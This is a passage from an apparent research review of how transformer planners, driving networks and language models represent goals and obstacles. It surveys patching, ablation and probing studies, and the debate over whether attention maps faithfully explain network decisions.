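The head therefore supplies both the target's location and a list, stored in the value weights during training, of nodes that have appeared on the way to that target. *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers* (2024) reports a graded version of such a list in a one-layer network without a feed-forward layer. In that network, the information copied from the goal tends to favour nodes closer to it in the graph, which helps explain why the network is biased towards short paths.

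A grid planner can't store such a list, because the walls change from map to map. A cell on the way to the top right corner in one map may be a wall in the next. A goal head in the Spatial Planning Transformer could copy the goal's position, but the network would still have to compute which neighbouring cells lead to it.

### What the list leaves out

The list covers only what the example paths included. Suppose the examples for the four-node graph were only the single steps from A to B, from A to C and from B to D. Node B would never have appeared after the start of a path to D, so the row for D would contain a 4 only for D itself. At A, the nodes B, C and D would each have a sum of 4 and a probability of about 33%, so the network would jump straight to D a third of the time, although there is no edge from A to D.

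Wang and colleagues tested this prediction by sorting their test problems by how many pieces of separate paths each solution had to join. Accuracy was usually much lower when a solution had to join several pieces, even in networks with six layers of six heads each. In the one-layer networks, the weights for nodes that could reach the target but had never appeared on a path to it were almost the same as the weights for nodes that couldn't reach it.

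The training objective explains part of this. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) shows that if a network's predictions depend only on the current node and the target, training pushes those predictions towards the frequencies in the example paths. If a pair of current node and target never occurs in the examples, the training error is the same whatever the network predicts for that pair.

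But later networks learned more than this account suggests. Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning*, measured the same kind of weights for three network designs and five sizes of graph. Nodes that could reach the target but hadn't appeared on a path to it consistently had lower weights than nodes that had appeared on one. In 13 of the 15 cases, however, their weights were higher than those of unreachable nodes and closer to those of the observed nodes. Trained networks can therefore learn some connections that no single example path contains.

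### When the graph changes every time

In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to write out a shortest path through a graph of at most ten nodes, given a shuffled list of its edges. In the second layer, one kind of head attended to edges that touch the current node, and another to edges that touch the target. Each problem came with a new graph, and the target's edges could be anywhere in the list, so the second kind of head had to find them again for each problem.

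The preference was strong in the network with four heads per layer. On a scale where the most-attended token in each problem scores 1, edges touching the target averaged 0.87 and other edges 0.04. The network with eight heads had several heads of each kind.

Cohen and colleagues also found that edges close together in the graph tend to have similar vectors after the first layer. They used this to write an ordinary algorithm that compares the edges at the current node with those at the target and moves along the closest match. It solved 99.32% of test problems, compared with 99.42% for the network, so the two kinds of head could supply enough information for nearly perfect planning. But they didn't switch the heads off, and the network may reach similar accuracy by a different method.

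### Removing the target from a network that flags mistakes

Feng and colleagues removed attention to the target in networks trained on two tasks. The networks had to find paths, as in *ALPINE*, and to output a special abort token after any step that didn't follow an edge. Half of the training sequences ended with such a step followed by the abort token.

Choosing the next node requires the current node and the target, while checking the last step requires the previous node and the current one. To check the step, the network also has to combine the previous and current nodes, because scoring each separately isn't enough. Suppose edges run from P to Q and from R to S, but not from P to S or from R to Q. If the network gave each node a score and added them, the two real edges would have the same combined total as the two false ones, so no cut-off could separate the real edges from the false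 ones.

Feng and colleagues intervened on one-layer, two-head networks, each trained on a different graph of 300 nodes. They cut correct paths short, added a node that the last remaining node had no edge to, and measured the probability of the abort token. They then removed attention from the final position to one token at a time and rescaled the rest. The table gives averages over six networks.

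| Attention removed | Target still reachable | All test cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.987 | 0.997 |
| To the previous node, main head only | 0.089 | 0.594 |
| To the previous node, other head only | 0.861 | 0.949 |
| To the previous node, both heads | 0.008 | 0.604 |
| To the target, both heads | 0.911 | 0.729 |
| To the current node, both heads | 0.997 | 0.998 |

The main head is the one that attends more to the previous node after an invalid step. When the target was still reachable, the abort response depended almost entirely on attention to the previous node and hardly at all on attention to the target.

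Several controls make it unlikely that the removal simply broke the network. Removing attention to the current node, with the same rescaling, changed almost nothing. Removing attention to the previous node after valid steps rarely caused an abort. Feng and colleagues also replaced the previous node in the input with one that made the last steps valid, a change that involves no abnormal activations. The abort probability fell to 0.001 when the target was reachable, close to the result of removing the attention.

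The last column is different because in about 82% of all cases the added node couldn't reach the target. The network had then made an invalid step and also reached a dead end, which is a second reason to abort. The two columns imply that in these cases, removing attention to the target lowered the abort probability from almost 1 to about 0.69, though the effect varied considerably between graphs. Attention to the target therefore affects the abort response mainly when the target can't be reached from the added node.

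The feed-forward layer computes whether to abort, using information supplied by attention. When Feng and colleagues set that layer's output to zero, the abort probability fell to 0.000, even though both attention heads were working normally.

The choice of the next node must depend on the target much more than the abort response after an invalid step does. In a one-layer network, the final position starts with only the current node and its place in the sequence, so any information about the target has to arrive through attention. If neither head attends to the target, two problems that differ only in their target must produce identical probabilities for the next node. A researcher who measured only the abort response could conclude that attention to the target hardly matters, although the network can't choose steps towards the target without it.

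Feng and colleagues report how removing attention to the target affects the abort probability, but not how it affects the routes. The number of routes that would fail depends on the graph. If every edge from the current node eventually led to the target, a network with no information about the target could still choose a good step.

### Testing the choice of the next step

A related experiment comes closer to testing the route. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer transformer with one attention head per layer to find the path from the root of a 16-node tree to a goal at the end of a branch. The input lists the tree's edges in random order, and the network gets 99.7% of paths exactly right.

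The network appears to work backwards from the goal. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025), which studies a similar task, explains why this is easier. In a tree, a node can have several children but only one parent, so going up from the goal never involves a choice.

In Brinkmann and colleagues' network, the head in the first layer copies the goal into the final token, from which the network predicts the next step. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the token's internal vector, could identify the goal perfectly after this layer but almost never before it. The head in the second layer then finds the edge leading to the goal and copies the goal's parent, the head in the third layer copies the grandparent, and so on. When this chain reaches a child of the current node, that child is the next step.

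Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account with causal scrubbing, a strict form of patching that keeps the information a head is supposed to carry and changes everything else. For the third-layer head, for example, they substituted its output from a different tree in which the goal had the same grandparent. For the first-layer head, the other tree only had to have the same goal. They measured the share of performance that survived as

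```
(scrubbed loss − random loss) / (normal loss − random loss)
```

where loss is the prediction error and the random loss comes from guessing evenly. The result was close to 100% for paths of up to five edges.

This suggests that the network needs only the goal from the first head's output. But a head that the network didn't use would pass the same test, because changing its output would do no harm. Removing the first head's attention to the goal would test whether the network needs the goal from that head. On longer paths, substituting the outputs of the last two heads led to confident mistakes, so the network was certainly using those outputs, but not in the way the account predicts.

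If the account is right for short paths, it matters when attention is removed. The fourth-layer head attends to an edge between two of the goal's ancestors, not to the goal. Removing its attention to the goal should therefore change very little, even though its output depends entirely on where the goal is.

### When no single head matters

Several heads may be able to do the same job, as in Baumgartner and colleagues' network, where each of six heads could transfer the direction. The clearest measurements of such redundancy come from two studies of language models rather than spatial planners. In one study the goal is the next part of a programming task, and in the other it is a rhyme.

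Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, asked a 64-layer coding model to write functions that carry out several small tasks in order, such as counting capital letters and then checking for palindromes. They found 122 heads that they call goal heads. Patching the outputs of these heads from one program into another, written in a different programming language, can make the model start the first program's task.

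Heads were blinded by restricting their attention to the first token of the text. The table shows how often the model still carried out the next task correctly, as judged by another language model. Without any intervention, it did so 92.5% of the time. The tests were repeated with a broader set of 250 goal heads.

| Intervention | 122 heads | 250 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Blind the goal heads | 85.4% | 15.8% |
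| Blind as many random heads | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Let only the goal heads read the task | 80.6% | 91.3% |
| Let only as many random heads read the task | 10.3% | 8.7% |

In the last two rows, the researchers stopped every head in layers 20 to 63 except the 122 goal heads from reading the description of the next task and the text after it. The goal heads were nearly enough by themselves, but the model could also do without them, so a researcher who removed only those heads could have dismissed them as unimportant.

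Sen Sharma and colleagues also replaced the 250 heads' stored keys and values for the task description with those from another prompt, and the model switched to the other prompt's task in about 94% of cases. With 250 random heads, it did so once in 512 attempts. The researchers multiplied the replacement values by four to make the effect clearer, which could push activations outside their normal range. Since they did the same with the random heads, the larger values alone don't explain the switch.

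Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied how the language model Gemma-3-27B completes rhyming couplets. From about layer 30 on, information about the rhyme affects the second line mainly through the line break rather than the word that ends the first line. When Ma and Rui replaced the line break's whole internal vector at the best layer with one from a couplet with a different rhyme, the second line followed the new rhyme 63% of the time.

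Patching any one head had no measurable effect. Ma and Rui then ranked the heads by how strongly they attended from the line break to the rhyme word. The top three directed at least 95% of their attention to that word, yet patching all three together had almost no effect. Adding the next two heads, which attended to the word much less, raised the success rate to 46%. A more selective patch, which changed only what the five heads received from the rhyme word, reached 57%. Patching random sets of heads had no effect. These figures come from five pairs of couplets with 20 completions each, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the increase from three heads to five is large.

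Testing heads one at a time could miss a group of heads that matters in the Spatial Planning Transformer. Its 40 heads can form 658,008 different groups of five, too many to test them all. A more practical experiment would remove attention to the goal from all 40 heads at once, then restore it one head at a time, starting with the heads that attend to the goal most. The experiment would record when the plan recovers.

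## Do the obstacles that receive the most attention change the plan the most?

The obstacles that receive the most attention don't reliably change the plan the most, at least in driving planners, where researchers have compared attention with effects on the plan most directly. The obstacles in driving are mostly other vehicles. Some of these planners represent each vehicle as a single token, so researchers can rank the vehicles by attention, delete them one at a time and see how the plan changes. In a test on more than 80,000 simulated scenes, attention tended to be higher on the vehicle directly ahead, whether or not that vehicle affected the plan.

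### Attention offered as an explanation

*PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022) presents a planner for the driving simulator CARLA. The planner represents each nearby vehicle as one token with its speed, position, orientation and size, and the route ahead as two more tokens. An extra token gathers information from all the others, and the network turns it into four future positions for the car. The planner learned by imitating a rule-based program, called the expert.

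To explain the network's decisions, Renz and colleagues ranked vehicles by the attention they received from the extra token, summed over all layers and heads. They tested the ranking by having the expert drive while detecting only the top-ranked vehicle. The expert kept 96.8% of its normal driving score, compared with 29.1% when it could detect only the nearest vehicle. In some scenes, however, a vehicle close behind the car received the most attention, and the ranking missed the vehicle that mattered.

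This test shows that the top-ranked vehicle was usually the one the expert needed to avoid, but not that it changed PlanT's own plan. The test also barely penalizes false alarms, because when no vehicle is in the way, the expert drives normally whichever one it detects.

PlanT's attention did less well when compared with human judgement. Gupta, Biswas and colleagues (2023), in *Object Importance Estimation using Counterfactual Reasoning for Intelligent Driving*, asked licensed drivers to watch short simulated videos and mark the vehicles and pedestrians they would watch out for. The researchers scored each ranking by its average precision, which is 1 if every important object ranks above every unimportant one. PlanT's attention scored 0.572, and ranking objects by nearness scored 0.630.

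But people also watch for vehicles that might do something dangerous later, and these needn't affect the current plan. Ranking vehicles by how much removing them changed a different driving network's plan scored only 0.466 against human labels. A low score against such labels is therefore weak evidence about what a planner uses.

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, extended the planner to pedestrians, traffic lights, stop signs and roadworks. They studied it by changing its input instead of inspecting its attention. When they removed the cones from a roadworks scene but left the large warning sign, the network planned to drive straight into the sign. It responded to the cones, though a person might well consider the sign the important object. When they moved the roadworks to the opposite lane, the network still swerved as if the roadworks were in its own lane.

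### Deleting one object at a time

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, compared PlanT 2.0's attention with its own plans. In each simulated scene they deleted every object in turn and recorded the change in the planned speed and in the planned path, measured as the average distance between matching points. They defined an object's relevance as

```
R = max( change in speed / 2.0 m/s,  change in path / 1.5 m )
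```

and called the object relevant if R was greater than 1. Suppose deleting a vehicle raises the planned speed by 3 m/s and moves the path by 0.3 metres. The two ratios are 1.5 and 0.2, so R is 1.5 and the vehicle is relevant.

The two divisors are noise floors. PlanT 2.0 gives each object a position in a list, and reordering the list changes the plan a little. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez set each floor so that only 1% of these changes exceeded it. The floors are high enough to hide some real effects. For example, a vehicle that slows the car by 1.5 m/s (5.4 km/h) counts as irrelevant if it barely changes the path.

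PlanT 2.0 has eight layers of eight heads. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez combined their attention in three ways: averaging the heads in the last layer, summing all 64 heads, and applying attention rollout, which multiplies the layers' matrices together. They then added up the attention each object received from the output tokens that control the car.

They ranked the objects by attention and selected those above the first large drop. Suppose four vehicles have scores of 30, 24, 10 and 9.5. The first score is 1.25 times the second, and the second is 2.4 times the third. With a threshold of 1.1, this rule selects one vehicle. With a threshold of 2.0, it selects two. If no drop is large enough, it selects none.

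Recall is the share of relevant objects that the rule selects, and precision is the share of selected objects that are relevant. The last layer did worst on both. The sum had higher recall than rollout but lower precision. The table gives the sum's recall at the threshold of 1.1 and its precision at the stricter threshold of 2.0. Lanes are counted per direction.

| Road | Recall, one relevant object | Recall, two relevant objects | Precision, one selected | Precision, two selected |
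|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single lane, straight | 98.3% | No such scenes | 27.9% | 25.8% |
| Several lanes, straight | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% | 18.5% |
| Single lane, junction | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% | 49.4% |
| Several lanes, junction | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% | 47.3% |

On a single-lane straight road, the only relevant object is normally the vehicle ahead, which attention also tends to favour. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that this bias comes from training. The expert that PlanT 2.0 imitates sets its speed from the distance and relative speed of the object ahead, so that object is usually worth attending to. But if the object is pulling away, deleting it may not change the plan.

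The bias does more harm at junctions. In one example, the vehicle ahead received more attention than a vehicle crossing the car's path, even though the vehicle ahead was leaving the junction and had no relevant effect on the plan. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez conclude that attention is a correlational measure of relevance, not a causal one, which agrees with earlier criticism of using attention to explain language models.

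### How much the scores prove

The recall of about 48% with two relevant objects looks worse than it is. At a threshold of 1.1, the rule selects only the highest-scoring object whenever its score is more than 10% above the second. If it selected exactly one object in every scene with two relevant objects, recall could not exceed 50%, and a recall of 48.6% would mean that the selected object was relevant about 97% of the time. Recall would be the same whether the other relevant object ranked second or tenth. Counting how often the two relevant objects took the top two places would test the ranking itself.

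The low precision is harder to dismiss, but it depends on how often anything in the scene is relevant. Recall includes only scenes with at least one relevant object, whereas precision also includes scenes with none, where every selection is wrong. A rule that always selected the vehicle ahead would have a precision of 28% if that vehicle mattered in 28% of scenes. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez don't compare attention with such a rule, so it is unclear whether attention adds any information beyond what the rule provides.

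Some of these false alarms may also be useful to the planner. It needs the speed and position of the vehicle ahead to determine that the vehicle is pulling away. Attention could supply this information, and the planner could use it to determine correctly that the vehicle doesn't affect the plan. Deleting the vehicle would then leave the plan unchanged.

The attention score also combines attention from 22 output tokens, of which 20 describe the path and only two set the speed. A vehicle that makes the car brake without changing its path might affect only the two speed tokens, and the other 20 could outweigh their attention in the score.

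Pooling attention across heads can similarly hide a head that ranks the obstacles correctly. Suppose a crossing vehicle changes the plan more than the vehicle ahead does. One head puts 90% of its attention on the crossing vehicle and none on the vehicle ahead, while the other 63 heads each put 5% on the crossing vehicle and 8% on the vehicle ahead. The totals are 4.05 for the crossing vehicle and 5.04 for the vehicle ahead, so the sum wrongly ranks the vehicle ahead higher.

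The study therefore doesn't rule out a single head that reliably picks out relevant obstacles. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that the sum has higher recall than rollout because some objects affect the plan through only a few heads or layers. If they are right, ranking objects by each head separately might reveal heads that identify relevant objects better than the sum does.

### Obstacles that back each other up

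Deletion has a weakness of its own. If two obstacles each suffice to slow the car, deleting either one leaves the other in place. Suppose two vehicles, A and B, cross a junction side by side, and the car must stop for either of them:

| Vehicles in the scene | Planned speed | Relevance of what was deleted |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 m/s | – |
| Only B | 0 m/s | 0 |
| Only A | 0 m/s | 0 |
| Neither | 8 m/s | 4 |

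Neither vehicle counts as relevant under the single-deletion test, although together they are the only reason for stopping. If these two vehicles received the most attention, the precision of attention in this scene would be zero.

A milder version of the problem occurs in a queue on a single-lane road. Suppose the car plans to drive at 4 m/s behind two slow vehicles, and would drive at 10 m/s on an empty road. Deleting the nearer vehicle might raise the planned speed only to 5 m/s, because the other is just beyond it. The nearer vehicle's relevance is then 0.5, so selecting it counts as a mistake. This could explain some of the low precision on straight roads, but measuring how much would require deleting vehicles together.

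Single deletion works well in other scenes. In one of Lusvarghi and Gozalvez's examples, two slow vehicles block both lanes. Deleting either opens a lane, so the test correctly counts both as relevant.

Obstacles can be redundant too. In the 5 by 5 grid from the first section, the third row has two obstacles side by side. Deleting either one leaves the second cell in the top row eleven moves from the goal, because the other still blocks the gap. Deleting both reduces the distance to seven. If a researcher deleted them only one at a time, a planner that got all these distances right would appear to ignore both obstacles.

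In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) described the problem with two pedestrians who both block a car. They asked people to mark every road user that influenced a self-driving car in real recordings, then deleted all the others. This changed the tested networks' error in predicting the car's path by an average of 25% to 38%. They interpreted this as a sign that the networks depend on irrelevant road users.

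Some of those road users may have mattered together. Rahimi, Luan and colleagues point out in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) that people had judged the road users individually, while the test removed them in groups. In a rule-based simulation of pedestrians, they found that removing more than two neighbours who didn't matter individually often changed a pedestrian's path. The simulation contains no trained network, so a network's mistakes can't explain the change.

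One remedy is to average a vehicle's effect over every order in which the vehicles could be deleted, which gives its Shapley value. In the junction example, deleting A has no effect if A is deleted first and raises the speed by 8 m/s if A is deleted second. Its average effect is 4 m/s, and so is B's, which gives each a relevance of 2. The drawback is the number of runs required. Ten objects can form 1,024 combinations, whereas deleting one object at a time takes only 11 runs, including one for the original scene. Testing every pair as well would take another 45 runs but would still miss effects that appear only when three or more objects are deleted together.

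Deletion can also give unstable rankings. *What Do They See?* (Panda, Maia and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to erase objects one at a time from 210 real street scenes, then gave the edited pictures to the driving model Alpamayo 1. Across three runs with different random seeds, only 39.7% of the objects ranked in the top three stayed there. Panda and colleagues suspect that the model combines cues, such as a person on a crossing and two red lights that all mean stop. The model also samples its routes at random, which could cause some of the instability. An attention ranking can't agree closely with a deletion ranking that changes this much between runs.

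### A region that matters

*VLG-Drive* reports a result that seems to favour attention. Its planner divides the images from three cameras into 1,530 cells and reads them with eight queries, one for each half-second of the next four seconds. The strip along the recorded route held 2.19% of the cells but received 12.89% of the attention.

The researchers replaced the features of this strip, and of other sets of cells, with the average features of the same camera and measured how far the planned positions moved:

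| Cells replaced | Average shift |
|---|---|
| The strip along the route | 0.414 m |
| As many random cells | 0.043 m |
| The 5% with the most attention | 0.717 m |
| A random 5% | 0.066 m |
| The 5% with the least attention | 0.0009 m |

The differences are large, but the test used only 12 scenes, three for each of four kinds of route command. The random cells are also a weak control, because they can fall in places that hardly matter for driving, and because scattered cells may have intact neighbours with similar information. A stricter control would replace a strip of the same shape elsewhere on the road.

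The planner's design also builds in some agreement between attention and effect. Its queries get information from the cells only through attention, and the cells don't exchange information while the planner reads them. A cell that receives almost no attention therefore contributes almost nothing directly, so the tiny shift in the last row is unsurprising.

In PlanT 2.0, object tokens exchange information in every layer, so a crossing vehicle could affect the plan through another object's token even if it receives little attention itself.

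The two studies also ask different questions. *VLG-Drive* compares a whole region with random cells, while Lusvarghi and Gozalvez compare individual objects, several of which may be close to the route. Suppose a scene has 20 vehicles, four of them near the route, and the planner responds as follows:

| Vehicle near the route | Share of attention | Change in speed if deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead, pulling away | 30% | 0 m/s |
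| In the next lane | 10% | 0.5 m/s |
| Crossing the route | 6% | 3.0 m/s |
| Parked at the roadside | 4% | 0.2 m/s |

These four make up 20% of the vehicles and receive 50% of the attention. Deleting them all would probably change the plan far more than deleting four distant vehicles, so the region would pass a test like the one in *VLG-Drive*. But the only vehicle whose deletion has an effect above the 2.0 m/s noise floor ranks third in attention, and deleting the top-ranked vehicle doesn't change the plan.

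## When does an attention map count as evidence of an internal representation?

To show that a planner represents obstacles internally, researchers need more than an attention map. It helps to separate four claims about an obstacle-attending head, because each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The head attends to obstacles | Attention weights on many maps, compared with a baseline |
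| Its output carries information about obstacles | A linear probe that reads obstacles off the output on new maps, or an analysis of the value part |
| Later layers can read this information | A change to this information alone, to which later layers respond as they do when a real wall moves |
| The plan depends on it | The same change, followed by the matching change in the predicted distances |

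Researchers should also run the probe on an untrained network for comparison, because a probe could probably recover the number of obstacles from an untrained head's output too.

A linear probe can't show that the plan depends on the information it detects, because researchers train the probe separately and it can pick up what the network ignores. Suppose a head writes two numbers into each cell's vector, one marking a wall above the cell and one marking a wall below. If every later layer multiplies the number for walls below by zero, a probe can still detect those walls perfectly, but erasing that number wouldn't change any predicted distance.

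A failed intervention based on a probe is also hard to interpret. In earlier work on maze solvers, researchers used linear probes to find passages but struggled to change the network's behaviour by altering what the probes had found. Spies and colleagues suggest an explanation. Their network Stan uses two features for each connection, one of which is shared by all connections, so changing the single direction that a probe finds would also disturb the shared feature. The network might therefore use the information even though the intervention fails.

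### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, language researchers disagreed about whether high attention to a word shows that the word matters to a network's prediction. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied networks that classify texts and answer questions. Most were recurrent networks, which read a text in both directions and produce one vector per word. An attention layer then averages the vectors, and the network bases its prediction on the average.

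Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explained the predictions, deleting a word with high attention should change the output more than deleting other words. On movie reviews, the rank correlation between a word's attention and the effect of deleting it was only about 0.3. They also expected very different attention weights to produce a different prediction. For one negative review, the network attended strongly to "waste", but they found weights that favoured "was" instead and gave the same output. Randomly shuffling the original weights typically changed the output by only 0.006.

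Attention matched a gradient-based measure of importance more closely in a simpler network that processes each word separately. On movie reviews, the rank correlation was about 0.65, compared with 0.37 for the recurrent network. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network mixes information from the whole text into each word's vector, so attention to the vector isn't attention to the word. The first layer of the Spatial Planning Transformer is like the simpler network because each token describes only its own cell, while the later layers are more like the recurrent network.

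Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed attention weights from trained text classifiers and rescaled the rest. In networks that attend to whole sentences, removing the weight on the most-attended sentence left the decision unchanged in at least 85% of cases on all four datasets. That sentence still mattered more than a random one. In 8.7% of cases on one dataset, removing the top sentence's weight changed the decision and removing a random sentence's weight didn't. The reverse happened in 1.3% of cases.

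They also ranked items by attention or by gradients and removed them in order until the decision changed. In 10 of the 16 networks that mixed information between words before the attention layer, ranking by gradients took fewer removals than ranking by attention in more than half of the test cases. In networks without this mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. This agrees with Jain and Wallace's explanation and is a reason to trust a planner's first-layer maps more than its later ones, although neither study tested transformers.

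### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the experiments with alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, while a trained network has to compute its weights from every text by the same rule. The search was also easy, because a movie review in their data averages 179 words, and many different weightings of that many words can give the same single number. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention can be one explanation among several, so finding another doesn't make it false.

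"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether each task needed learned attention, by training networks that gave every word equal weight. Performance was measured by F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. For sorting news into business and world stories, the score was 0.960 with equal weights and 0.964 with learned ones. Learned attention made little difference on this task, so changing the weights in a network trained on it is weak evidence about attention in general. For detecting diabetes from hospital records, learned attention was useful, raising the score from 0.706 to 0.775.

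Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained a second network to match the first one's predictions while attending to different words. This worked, but they couldn't make the attention weights differ from the originals as much as Jain and Wallace's search had. To test whether the new weights were as informative as the old ones, they supplied different sets of weights to a simple network that processes each word separately. The table gives the simple network's F1 scores.

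| Attention weights supplied | Movie reviews | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.863 | 0.404 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.888 | 0.699 |
| From the original recurrent network | 0.905 | 0.753 |
| From the network trained to attend elsewhere | 0.700 | 0.503 |

The original weights therefore contained information about which words matter, and another network could use it. The alternative weights were much less useful on three of the four datasets, but just as useful on the fourth, which concerned types of anaemia.

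Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on the kind of explanation one wants. A plausible explanation makes sense to people, while a faithful one correctly describes how the network reached its output. The purpose Chaplot and colleagues proposed for attention to nearby obstacles is plausible, but it is faithful only if the network uses those heads in that way.

The two sides are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. Learned attention isn't arbitrary, but it doesn't reliably identify what a prediction depends on. It's less clear how far this applies to planners. A review often contains several passages that are each enough to classify it, so losing one may not change the prediction. A single gap in a wall can change the distances across half the map, so attention to particular cells might matter more in a planner. On the other hand, the planner has 40 heads that could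 replace one another, so any single head's attention might matter less than in the text classifiers, which have only one or two attention layers.

### Later work

A trained network can be accurate and still have misleading attention, even when the right place to attend is known. *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (Pandey and Vashisht, 2022) showed this for tasks in which only a small segment of the input determines the answer. Training methods that encourage attention to fewer items made the networks more interpretable.

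In their January 2026 review, Kadem and Zheng describe two requirements for a faithful account of which components matter. Removing the components identified as important should do substantial harm, and removing those identified as unimportant should do little. Both requirements assume that the effect of removing one head doesn't depend on which other heads are present.

That assumption often fails. Kadem and Zheng warn of backup heads, which become active only when another head is missing, and of heads that serve different functions on different inputs. Suppose one head in a planner attends to obstacles when the query cell is beside a wall and to the goal otherwise. Removing the whole head would damage both functions, and the total error wouldn't show which loss was responsible. Removing only its attention to obstacles would separate the two effects.

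### Many attention maps, one output

The 2019 dispute rests mainly on experiments, as *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out, but there is also a mathematical argument. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) calls attention weights identifiable if the head's output uniquely determines them. Suppose a head copies the values 0, 1 and 2 from three cells. Weights of 20%, 60% and 20% give an average of 1, and so do weights of 40%, 20% and 40%. The middle cell is the brightest in one attention map and the dimmest in the other, but later layers receive the same number.

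On a 15 by 15 grid, each query cell has a row of 225 attention weights. The Spatial Planning Transformer's vectors contain 64 numbers. If its eight heads divide these equally, which is the usual arrangement, each head's value vectors contain 8. A change to the row leaves the output alone if it satisfies one equation for each of those 8 numbers, plus one that keeps the sum of the weights at one:

```
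225 − 8 − 1 = 216
```

The attention row can therefore change in at least 216 independent directions without affecting the head's output. Softmax weights are always positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them all positive. On a 50 by 50 map, there are at least 2,491 such directions.

Some of the attention maps that would produce the same output look very different. The head described earlier, which copies column numbers, outputs 10.4 with 60% of its attention on a goal in column 12. It would also output 10.4 with 60% of its attention on cells in column 10, 40% on column 11 and almost none on the goal.

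How much of a head's attention map is ambiguous depends on what the head copies. If it copies a 1 from the goal and a 0 from every other cell, an output of 0.6 means that 60% of its attention is on the goal, but the other 40% could be divided among the remaining cells in any way. If it copies a 1 from every obstacle and a 0 from every other cell, the output gives the obstacles' total share of attention but not how they divide it. The map is also less ambiguous when nearly all the attention is on one cell. The other weights are already near zero, so a very different map would have to move attention from that cell to the others. This would leave the output unchanged only if that cell's value were close to a weighted average of the others' values.

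Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output. In the language model BERT, this eliminated a peak in attention to the separator marker in the middle layers. The same calculation could show whether a planner head's high attention to a wall affects that head's output. But the corrected weights can be negative, which makes them hard to read as shares of attention.

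Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, modify the correction so that the weights still add up to one. They argue that a faithful explanation must support a statement of the form "if the attention had been different, the prediction would have been different", and that their corrected weights do so. When they replaced one set of corrected weights with another, the predictions changed. They also argue that these weights are never negative, but in the three-cell example, original weights of 98%, 1% and 1% become corrected weights of about 82%, 33% and −15%.

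### What the scoring part allows

An alternative attention row matters less if the head could never produce it. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, point out that the argument so far considers only the value part. The planner's queries and keys would have 8 numbers each, so the full 225-by-225 score table would have a rank of at most 8, and every row in it would be a combination of the same eight rows or fewer.

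Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this limit on movie reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, with queries and keys of 64 numbers each. For each review, they built 1,000 alternative sets of attention weights that would leave the head's output unchanged. The head could not have produced any of them, because they required scores with too high a rank. But the alternatives were random, so there might be rarer ones that the head could produce. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that attention weights are more identifiable than people had thought, but not always unique.

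The limit is even tighter for a trained planner on a particular map. The keys of all 225 cells are then fixed, so the 8 numbers in the query determine every score in the row. Keeping the head's output the same imposes 8 equations on those 8 numbers, which usually leaves isolated solutions instead of a continuous range.

The 216 directions mean that attention can change a lot without affecting the plan. The head may not have needed a bright cell, as long as other cells supplied the same values. This doesn't mean that the network could have used any of the alternative attention rows, or that the row researchers read off the network is wrong.

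### What attention maps are good for

Attention maps show where information can enter a cell directly, and they can nearly rule out some routes. Suppose a first-layer head puts 0.1% of a cell's attention on the goal, and the longest vector it could copy from any cell has length 5. The goal then contributes a vector no longer than 0.005. If the same is true of all eight heads in that layer, the cell receives almost nothing directly from the goal there. A later layer could amplify a very small signal, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the cell got no usable information about the goal by this route.

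Attention maps also take little compute to produce. The planner has 225 × 225 links between cells in each of its 40 heads, or 2,025,000 in all, and one run of the network gives the attention weight of every link. Removing the links one at a time would take one run per link, or about 82 minutes for a single input map at the 2.44 milliseconds per map that Chaplot and colleagues report. An attention map can narrow the links down to a few worth testing. Spies and colleagues, for example, began with a pattern of attention to connections and followed it through value weights, features and patching to changes in the route.

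### A test of the 2021 readings

Researchers could test all three of Chaplot and colleagues' interpretations on a retrained network. The paper gives most of the training procedure, including 40 passes through the 100,000 training maps in batches of 20. It would be sensible to train about five copies and first check that they plan accurately, counting any optimal move as correct, as Chaplot and colleagues did. The researchers would then pick candidate heads using one set of maps and test them on another.

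To test the goal reading, they would move only the goal and see whether the head's attention follows it. They would then patch in the head's output, at every query cell, from a donor map with the same walls and a different goal. If the plan uses what the head copies from the goal, the predicted distances should shift towards those for the donor map:

```
shift = Σ (patched − original)(donor − original) / Σ (donor − original)²
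```

The sums run over all free cells except the two goals. A shift of 0 means the predictions did not move towards the donor's distances, and 1 means they moved all the way. If a cell's distance is 4 on the original map and 10 on the donor map, a patched prediction of 7 gives a shift of 0.5 for that cell. Unrelated damage would usually leave the overall shift near 0.

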